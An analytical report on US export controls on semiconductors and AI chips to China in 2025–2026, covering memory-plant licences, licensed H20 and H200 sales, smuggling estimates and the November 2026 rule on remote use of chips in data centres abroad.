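BIS worked with Solidigm on several drafts of its application and left the decision open without formally refusing the licence. Solidigm also needed the Treasury Department to waive separate restrictions on American investment in China, and Treasury officials said they would wait for the Commerce Department.

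On 4 December 2026 The Korea Times reported, in *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory*, that Solidigm had given up the New York plan, with the Dalian licences still not granted. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to remove obstacles to the investment. One person familiar with the decision said a weaker NAND market had also contributed. The research firm TrendForce had found prices falling across all NAND products in November and expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. Two new plants would therefore have been a risky investment even with the licences.

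### Licences for 2027

In early November the Commerce Department and SK Hynix were negotiating a separate licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027. On 9 December, about three weeks before the 2026 licences were due to end, 권 (2026) wrote in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*, on the South Korean news site iNews24, that Samsung and SK Hynix had reportedly not yet received permission to bring in equipment for 2027. That need not mean a refusal, since the approvals for 2026 came at the end of 2025.

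Congress was meanwhile considering a law that would treat foreign-owned plants in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH Act, a plan to bring allies' controls on chip-making equipment up to the American level. Its main targets are the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of that equipment. The text would exempt existing plants whose owners and ultimate parents are based outside China and other countries of concern, but Samsung and SK Hynix would still need their American licences.

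A former senior Commerce Department official warned that yearly licences could gradually turn the Korean plants into producers of outdated chips, according to Edaily's *前 美상무부 관리 "삼성·SK 中공장, 1년 허가에 구형 공장 전락 우려"* (2026). The South Korean newspaper also asked whether the policy serves American and Korean interests during a worldwide shortage of memory chips. TrendForce's forecast weakens that objection for NAND but does not cover the DRAM that SK Hynix makes in Wuxi.

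### Limits on activity and limits on growth

Nvidia's position is that its Shanghai staff may do research and support but do not receive GPU designs to modify. The memory companies may keep making chips but not increase output or make better ones. BIS could check the limits on the memory companies much more easily than the limit on Nvidia's staff.

Chip-making machines are large, have serial numbers and pass through customs. Their manufacturers usually install them and send engineers to service them. BIS can compare deliveries with the quantities in the licence and inspect the plant. It can also learn about the technology from the products, because a laboratory can buy a memory chip, cut it open and count the layers.

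Officials still have to decide what to measure. Suppose a plant processes 100,000 silicon wafers a month and moves from 128 layers of memory cells to 192. If each layer stores as much as before, the plant produces 50 per cent more storage from the same number of wafers. An inspector who counted only wafers would find no expansion. Conversely, a ban on upgrades without a limit on capacity would let the plant expand by adding older machines.

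To check a research centre, BIS would have to rely mostly on the company's own records. Nvidia's design systems presumably log who opens which file, and BIS could ask for the logs and compare them with Nvidia's licences. BIS could then detect an engineer in Shanghai downloading the layout of a controlled chip, but not a colleague in California describing the layout on a video call, although the rules treat both as exports of technology. The boundary between permitted and forbidden work is also less clear than in a factory. An engineer in Shanghai who tests a chip, finds a fault and suggests how to fix the circuit has contributed to the design without receiving the design files.

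### What the government gains from yearly renewal

TSMC had warned in its annual report that the US government could withdraw validated end-user status at any time. But the status continued until officials withdrew it, which required them to publish a decision and defend it to an ally. An annual licence expires unless officials renew it, so the government can now stop supplies just by being slow to act.

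Annual renewal also means that companies have to tell officials each year what equipment they need, and officials can change the quantities or use the renewal as a bargaining tool. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on US-China relations, said that the Dalian expansion would not go forward "without a green light from the White House", which suggests that the decision depended on more than the application's technical merits. The bargaining produced neither the larger plant in Dalian nor the new ones in New York.

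This flexibility leaves the companies uncertain about future supplies. A production line takes years to earn back its cost, so a manager who knows what equipment will be available only until December has good reason to build the next line in South Korea. BIS may welcome that outcome, but its threat to refuse renewal weakens as a plant ages, because the owner has less to lose if supplies stop.

A yearly licence would give BIS less control over a research centre than over a memory plant. If BIS refused to renew a memory plant's licence, the plant would eventually run short of American parts and service. If BIS withdrew permission to send design technology to Shanghai, Nvidia's engineers there would receive no new files, but they would keep what they had already learned.

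## 2025 and 2026: sales to China licensed on conditions

From August 2025, the US government licensed sales of some AI chips to Chinese customers and sought a share of the proceeds. By late 2026, the rules depended on the chip. Sellers treated Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, as banned from China because licence applications for them faced a presumption of denial. They could apply to sell the older H200 if they met a long list of conditions and paid a 25 per cent tariff. The slowest chips needed no licence. Officials could also change the rules for a single chip within months, as they did for Nvidia's H20.

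### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for China, and it fell just below the October 2023 licensing thresholds. It has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, and a chip of that speed needed a licence only if its density was 3.2 or more. The H20 also has fast memory, which helps companies run trained AI models for many users.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia 2025). It also recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy, because customers elsewhere had little reason to want a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $45 billion for the next quarter, after an expected loss of about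 $8 billion in H20 revenue.

In August the government granted licences for the H20 and for AMD's MI308, a similar chip. In return, President Trump said, the companies would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. If Nvidia had recovered the full $8 billion, it would have paid $1.2 billion and kept $6.8 billion, so it had a strong reason to agree. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

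Critics objected that the payment was illegal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay voluntarily, but this is a weak answer because they could not make the sales without a licence. The objection was unlikely to reach a court soon, because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences.

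Another objection concerned security, since a payment to the US government does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some members of Congress were concerned about the approvals and about Trump's negotiation of export control terms with China. Few sales followed, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

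### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25 per cent of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

Officials reportedly based the decision partly on the progress of Huawei's AI processors. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system as fast as Nvidia's NVL72. The officials had also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

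CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend chips and NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell chips, so comparing the systems does not directly compare the chips. If the systems perform equally, Huawei needs more than five chips to match one of Nvidia's. The number of chips Huawei can make is therefore at least as important as the speed of its best system.

The administration also argued that the chips it would allow were generations behind the latest technology, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper family, which came before Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it was far better than anything Nvidia could previously sell in China.

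The government collected its 25 per cent differently from the H20 share. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), it charged a tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, so this arrangement is easier to defend, although a critic could still call it an export tax in effect. Nvidia could not easily avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan, because licence applications for direct shipments still faced a presumption of denial.

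### Conditions on supply

The rule of 15 January 2026 allows case-by-case review only for chips that were already on sale in the United States. AMD's MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, just under the rule's limit of 21,000. An applicant that meets every condition can still be refused a licence.

Applicants certify most of the conditions themselves, and BIS committed to checking the relevant parts routinely. Applicants can also promise the certification and provide it later, as long as they do so before the chips leave the country.

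The exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States for any of the applicant's advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times. BIS can check this by comparing promised and actual delivery dates in the company's order book. But BIS would not see orders that customers never placed because a salesperson told them to expect a long wait.

The applicant must also show that the exports will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. This is harder to verify because it depends on what the foundry would have made instead. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes, so a production slot for one could often go to the other. TSMC's schedule shows what it made, but BIS would have to rely largely on the companies' account of what it would otherwise have made. The condition does not mention memory,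 although each H200 uses high-bandwidth memory that could otherwise go into a chip for an American customer.

The 50 per cent cap limits the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to half the total TPP of that product shipped to American users since it went on sale. Every H200 has the same TPP, so for H200s the cap effectively limits the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American users, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

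BIS can check the cap fairly well against sales records and customs data. The count of American users is the weakest point, since server manufacturers buy many of the chips and may send the finished servers abroad. The cap also stops companies from designing a chip only for China, because such a chip would have no American sales to count.

Nvidia and AMD each have an allowance for each qualifying product, and every new sale in the United States increases it, so the cap does not set a fixed limit on China's computing power. A chip sold in 2024 still counts toward the allowance after its American owner has replaced it.

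### Conditions on the buyer

The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for a military or weapons-related use and that no barred organisation will be able to use them remotely. Remote use matters because large Chinese internet companies rent out computing power. The buyer must have procedures for checking its customers. The applicant must describe these procedures and the physical security at the buyer's site to BIS, and list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

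BIS can compare the listed names with its own records before it grants a licence. The list is less useful afterwards, because a large cloud company gains and loses customers every day. A listed customer might also be renting the chips for someone else. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China, and the buyer controls the records of who used its machines.

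The rule also bars a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, to a user whom the applicant has not disclosed to BIS, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, though Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download. BIS would have trouble enforcing this, because published weights do not normally reveal which chips the company used, and a company that also owns other chips could say it had trained the model on those.

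### Independent testing

The laboratory that tests each shipment must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale apart from its fee. Its staff check that the chips' speed, memory and connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the licence application.

The laboratory testing condition gives BIS more reliable evidence than any of the others, because an outside expert examines the chips directly. It would help detect a company that shipped a faster chip under the H200's name. The laboratory chooses which chips to sample, and the rule sets no sample size. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large shipment were too fast, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37 per cent of the time.

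In a press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), BIS said the laboratory would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule requires it only to confirm the chips' technical capabilities and functions. The test ends before the chips leave the country, so it provides no evidence about who later uses them.

### The 879,868 approvals

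Congress had sought information about the H200 decision from the start. In *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025), two senior Democrats demanded the material that the law entitled them to see. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records, which are usually confidential, under a national-interest exception.

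Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr reports that BIS approved exactly 879,868 from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers, grouped here by parent company.

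| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

These approvals add up to 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers.

Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) pointed out. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. Some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their chips. The list does not by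 itself forbid exports, and BIS uses a separate definition of a "military end user". BIS could approve a sale to Tencent under its own rule only if it judged that Tencent did not meet that definition.

Inquisitr reported that every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that Nvidia's applications named two companies he suspected of being fronts for smugglers, but he did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. BIS responded that several government agencies take part in its decisions and that Congress had also received information on refusals. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, did not think officials were approving everything, noting that they had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested.

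The 50 per cent cap may explain part of that gap. To export all 3.4 million chips, the companies would have needed to ship 6.8 million of the same products to American users, and exporting just the 879,868 approved chips would have required about 1.76 million. AMD's listed approvals total 300,000 chips. If those were all MI325Xs, AMD would have needed to ship at least 600,000 of that model in the United States. Neither company publishes such figures, so outsiders cannot check whether BIS applied the cap strictly.

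### Why few chips arrived

The records date from 11 May 2026 and mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that H200 exports had begun but were "very few" (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). BIS was still approving buyers then, including a unit of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

Sales then increased, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

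The Chinese government was the main known obstacle to larger deliveries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but their government was reluctant to let them rely more on American technology. Under US export rules, chips in Hong Kong had already reached China, but Beijing controlled their entry to the mainland.

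The figure of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, though Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of them. The figure is also slightly higher than the most Nvidia chips BIS could have approved by May, which is 580,000 after subtracting AMD's listed approvals. Later approvals could explain the difference, or the estimate may be too high.

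On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the decision was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, and BIS had just announced its new rule on remote access. On the day of Kress's statement, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Any of these events, or the unsold stock in Hong Kong, could have contributed to the decision.

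At the start of December 2026, Nvidia therefore had US approval for sales it was no longer making, and its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 included none of them. Kress's statement did not cover AMD, which had approval for at least 300,000 chips and said only that it complied with US export laws.

### The case for conditional sales

Licensed sales earn money for American companies and the US government. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would have produced about $600 million in tariffs if customs officials valued the chips at the selling price. If Nvidia had sold 580,000 H200s at $30,000 each, it would have received about $17 billion and the government more than $4 billion.

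The revenue argument for Nvidia's sales to China has weakened. The H20 brought in about 10 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter when the government stopped its sale. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed Hopper sales made up about 2 per cent of the company's reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

Huang relied more on the argument about dependence. He said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Engineers who have written programs with CUDA would have to adapt much of that work to switch to Huawei. Every sale by Nvidia could also deprive Huawei of money to develop better chips. But the Chinese government was promoting self-reliance long before the H200 decision, and its import limits show that it can prevent the dependence Huang wanted to create.

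### The case against them

Opponents of the sales worry about the computing power China would gain. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance Mast's bill, which would let Congress block individual chip exports, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported.

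The approvals were large by the standards of earlier policy. If each of the 879,868 approved chips were at least as fast as the H200, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion or more. That is more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Malaysia by the end of 2027.

How much the approved American chips would add to China's own supply depends on Huawei's output. If an Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, 3 million of them made in a year would have a combined TPP of about 36 billion, and the American chips would add nearly 40 per cent to that. If Huawei made only 500,000, the American chips would more than triple the supply. Officials reportedly used high forecasts of Huawei's output to justify the H200 decision, and those forecasts also make the sales look less dangerous. Opponents who doubt the forecasts therefore have more reason to worry. These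 figures compare only peak speed and ignore differences in memory and software.

Both sides' arguments also depend on whether Chinese companies would buy H200s instead of Huawei's chips or in addition to them. If the H200s replaced Huawei's chips, China would gain less computing power and become more dependent on Nvidia, as supporters hope. But if Chinese companies wanted more chips than Huawei could make, they would probably buy both. Huawei would then lose few sales, and China would gain nearly all the computing power of the imported chips. The strong demand reported in China makes this second outcome more likely, at least until Huawei can make enough chips to meet that demand.

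## 2025 and 2026: resale, Chinese-owned buyers and remote use of chips already abroad

The US government knows about the H200s sold to China under licence, but Chinese companies also use many American chips that no licence covers. Smugglers have brought some of these into China. The owners of data centres in countries such as Malaysia rent others to Chinese customers over the internet. In 2026 BIS tried to restrict these routes, with guidance on Chinese-owned buyers in May and a rule on remote use and high-risk destinations in November.

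### Why in-country transfers are hard to police

A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China should leave customs records in all three places. Smugglers can describe the goods falsely, but they have to deceive several authorities, and researchers can check the records for inconsistencies.

The only record of an in-country transfer may be a private invoice. Suppose a data-centre operator in Johor, in southern Malaysia, buys 1,000 H100s and a year later sells 200 of them to a company nearby. The chips cross no border, so no customs officer sees them, and they might even stay in the same rack. If the sale needs a US licence, a Malaysian company has to realise this and apply to an agency in Washington. Nvidia may not know about the sale, because it sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell the servers on to distributors and operators. A change of end use is even harder to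 notice, because the owner stays the same too.

Many controls on end uses apply only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A seller who suspects that a buyer is a front therefore can't avoid liability by not asking questions. But investigators have to prove what the seller knew, and the emails that would prove it are often stored abroad. When a licence requirement depends only on the destination, investigators need to prove little more than where the chip went.

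### Evidence from prosecutors, journalists and procurement records

The strongest evidence of smuggling comes from criminal cases, because prosecutors must identify specific people and shipments. The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, though The Wire China (2026) noted that President Trump's announcement about the H200 that day overshadowed it. Prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Quartz reported that police in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million.

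The two cases together involve $550 million. Quartz also described a smuggler's $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $550 million would buy about 11,000 H100s.

Journalists have found signs of a larger trade. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation of middlemen and data-centre operators who sold restricted chips in China, including Nvidia's newer B200. According to Quartz, Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, though these plans are not proof that the chips arrived.

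Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had no evidence of diversion, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that diversion was taking place. Jensen Huang had argued that AI servers are easy to track because they weigh nearly two tons, but that is true only of the largest systems. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, which an ordinary van can carry.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington that studies illicit trade, found in Chinese government procurement records that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. That is far too few to train a leading AI model, but most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The purchases are therefore relevant to the risk of military use, which BIS gave as its reason for the 2022 letter to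 Nvidia.

### Evidence from trade statistics

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of H100 servers at $50,000 per chip, it would represent about 64,000 chips.

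The research firm SemiAnalysis published a much higher figure in December 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China despite the restrictions. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the server and cooling. SemiAnalysis tracks chips through the supply chain and has consistently counted more leaving the factories than it can find in data centres outside China.

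To support this figure with public data, Nanos and colleagues point out that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is too high for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis puts the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips.

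The trade figures are good evidence that smuggling is extensive, but they can't establish the total of 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources, and some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or unreported data centres. Some of the 2026 gap between Taiwan's and China's records might also be licensed H200s, which were made in Taiwan and travelled to China through the United States.

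### Estimates of the total

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI put the true figure between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90 per cent confidence, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

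Even the low end of this range is large compared with licensed trade. Epoch AI's median is about eight times the roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

None of these methods can detect a chip that changes hands within Malaysia, or one that stays there and is used remotely by a Chinese customer. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) included remote use and concluded that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

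### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in South-East Asia. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. According to the New York Times, the US Justice Department took over a Commerce Department investigation of the company.

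Sending Megaspeed's servers to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout this period. Renting them to Alibaba while they stayed in South-East Asia was generally lawful until November 2026. Whether Nvidia needed a licence to sell them to Megaspeed depended on where Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left exporters unsure about the 2023 licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent. Some wondered whether they could ship H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence.

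On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance that the requirement still applied. Lawyers and exporters disagreed about whether the guidance closed a gap or restated existing law. Those who saw a gap could point out that BIS had promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and had not said that any part of it would survive. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which parts of the rule remained valid, particularly the parts that wrote earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

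The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the better argument based on the text. The requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had never been removed from the Export Administration Regulations, and a press release can't repeal a regulation. BIS again treated the requirement as an existing control in its November rule.

The answer matters most for chips shipped during the year before the guidance. If BIS only restated existing law, every unlicensed shipment to a Chinese-owned buyer in that year was a violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but criminal prosecutors have to prove that the exporter broke the law wilfully, which would be difficult if the exporter had relied on BIS's announcement.

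### The suspended rule on affiliates

The headquarters test applies to buyers with any Chinese parent, but only for certain advanced products. In September 2025, BIS adopted a different ownership test for companies on the Entity List and some other restricted lists. Previously, the restrictions applied to a listed company's subsidiary only if BIS listed it too or if it was buying for its parent. A listed company could therefore set up new subsidiaries faster than officials could list them.

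The affiliates rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they own 50 per cent or more. BIS adds their stakes together, so if one listed company owns 30 per cent of a Singaporean distributor and another owns 25 per cent, a supplier has to treat the distributor as listed. The rule can cover products much simpler than AI chips, because for many listed companies the licence requirement applies to everything subject to the EAR.

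The rule was in force for about six weeks. After a trade truce between the United States and China, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without explaining why. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, suppliers will have to trace their customers' owners from that date.

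### When renting out chips needs a licence

In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, as Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data to a distant computer and gets back results receives none of these from the computer's owner. A Chinese AI company that could not import H100s could therefore rent time on H100s in another country.

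The November 2026 rule's new section 744.24 controls the chips that a data centre uses, but does not declare that renting them is an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips or computers if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement covers data centres anywhere outside the United States and depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, although Johnson's report describes the restrictions as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. The supplier can't avoid the requirement by building the chips into a mostly foreign server, because the *de minimis* rule does not apply.

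"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre exceeds the threshold once it provides 758 H100s to Chinese companies, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small compared with those leading companies now use, but it is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. With 758 such chips running continuously, the same work would take about five months. TPP measures speed rather than total work, so the threshold alone does not distinguish renting 1,000 chips for a weekend from renting them for a year.

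Suppose an operator in Japan rents 600 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 9.5 million, to a Chinese games company. It then rents 200 more to a Chinese carmaker, which brings the total to about 12.7 million. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies", so it is not obvious whether the two customers count together. The operator would be safer assuming that they do.

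The operator also has to count its sites together if they are "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Five hundred H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka would each be below the threshold as separate sites, but together they would exceed it if the operator ran them as one system for a Chinese customer.

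The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese video company could use 2,000 rented H100s to rank videos, but the operator would need a licence if the company used them to train a chatbot. BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial for shipping most of the same chips to China.

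### Later changes of use and the 90-day deadline

When they buy chips, many operators don't know who their customers will be. Section 744.24 therefore also applies if a data centre later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. An operator in Japan might buy 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and offer 1,000 of them to a Chinese company two years later. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change in their end use as an in-country transfer. The operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export.

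Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue the service. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". This appears to mean that an operator could be refused chips in future, rather than fined for using the ones it has. Morrison Foerster points out that it is unclear how the deadline fits with the exemption for recommender systems.

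### The licence requirement for five countries

Since the November rule, a supplier has also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS said the five had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

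Under this requirement, the sale of 200 H100s in Johor ordinarily needs a licence whatever the seller knows. Before November, investigators might have had to prove that the seller knew about a Chinese buyer or a forbidden use. They now have less to prove, but the sale is no easier to detect.

Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence, provided the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company could equip a data centre in Malaysia without applying, while a Malaysian competitor would need a licence for the same servers. The American company would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it planned to rent more than 757 H100s to Chinese customers.

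The requirement had immediate effects. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported on 8 December that the requirement had disrupted smuggling through the region and that a shortage of chips was threatening to slow AI development in China. The requirement had also moved some of the smuggling to Europe, where most destinations need no licence.

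### Objections to the November rule

The halt in shipments hurt South-East Asian operators that had broken no law. Nanos and colleagues write that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. BIS tried to limit the harm by exempting recommender systems and American-owned companies and by reviewing remote-use licences case by case. These measures do little for a Malaysian company whose business plan depended on Chinese customers. Even if it eventually gets a licence, it may have to pay for an idle building until then.

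The Export Control Reform Act authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. This clearly covers new shipments to a data centre. It also covers a switch from Japanese to Chinese customers if a change of end use counts as a transfer, as the EAR have said since 2016. BIS's authority is weakest over a data centre that received its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customers ever since. The chips have not moved and their use has not changed, so it is hard to say what the licence would authorise. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

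BIS describes the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls". That fairly describes its purpose, since a Chinese company can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. But if the statute covers only items, that purpose does not give BIS power over a service. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that SemiAnalysis listed in December as upcoming legislation, would settle much of the question by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access.

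Companies also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, though they can do so until 19 January 2027. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. The officials who will have to answer industry's comments therefore did not draft the rule.

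**Enforcement.** BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. An operator can ask for company documents and check public registers, but it may not find an owner hidden behind several companies. It also can't easily tell whether a customer is running a recommender system or a chatbot, because customers often encrypt their data and run their own software. BIS's main answer is to threaten governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls on the whole country.

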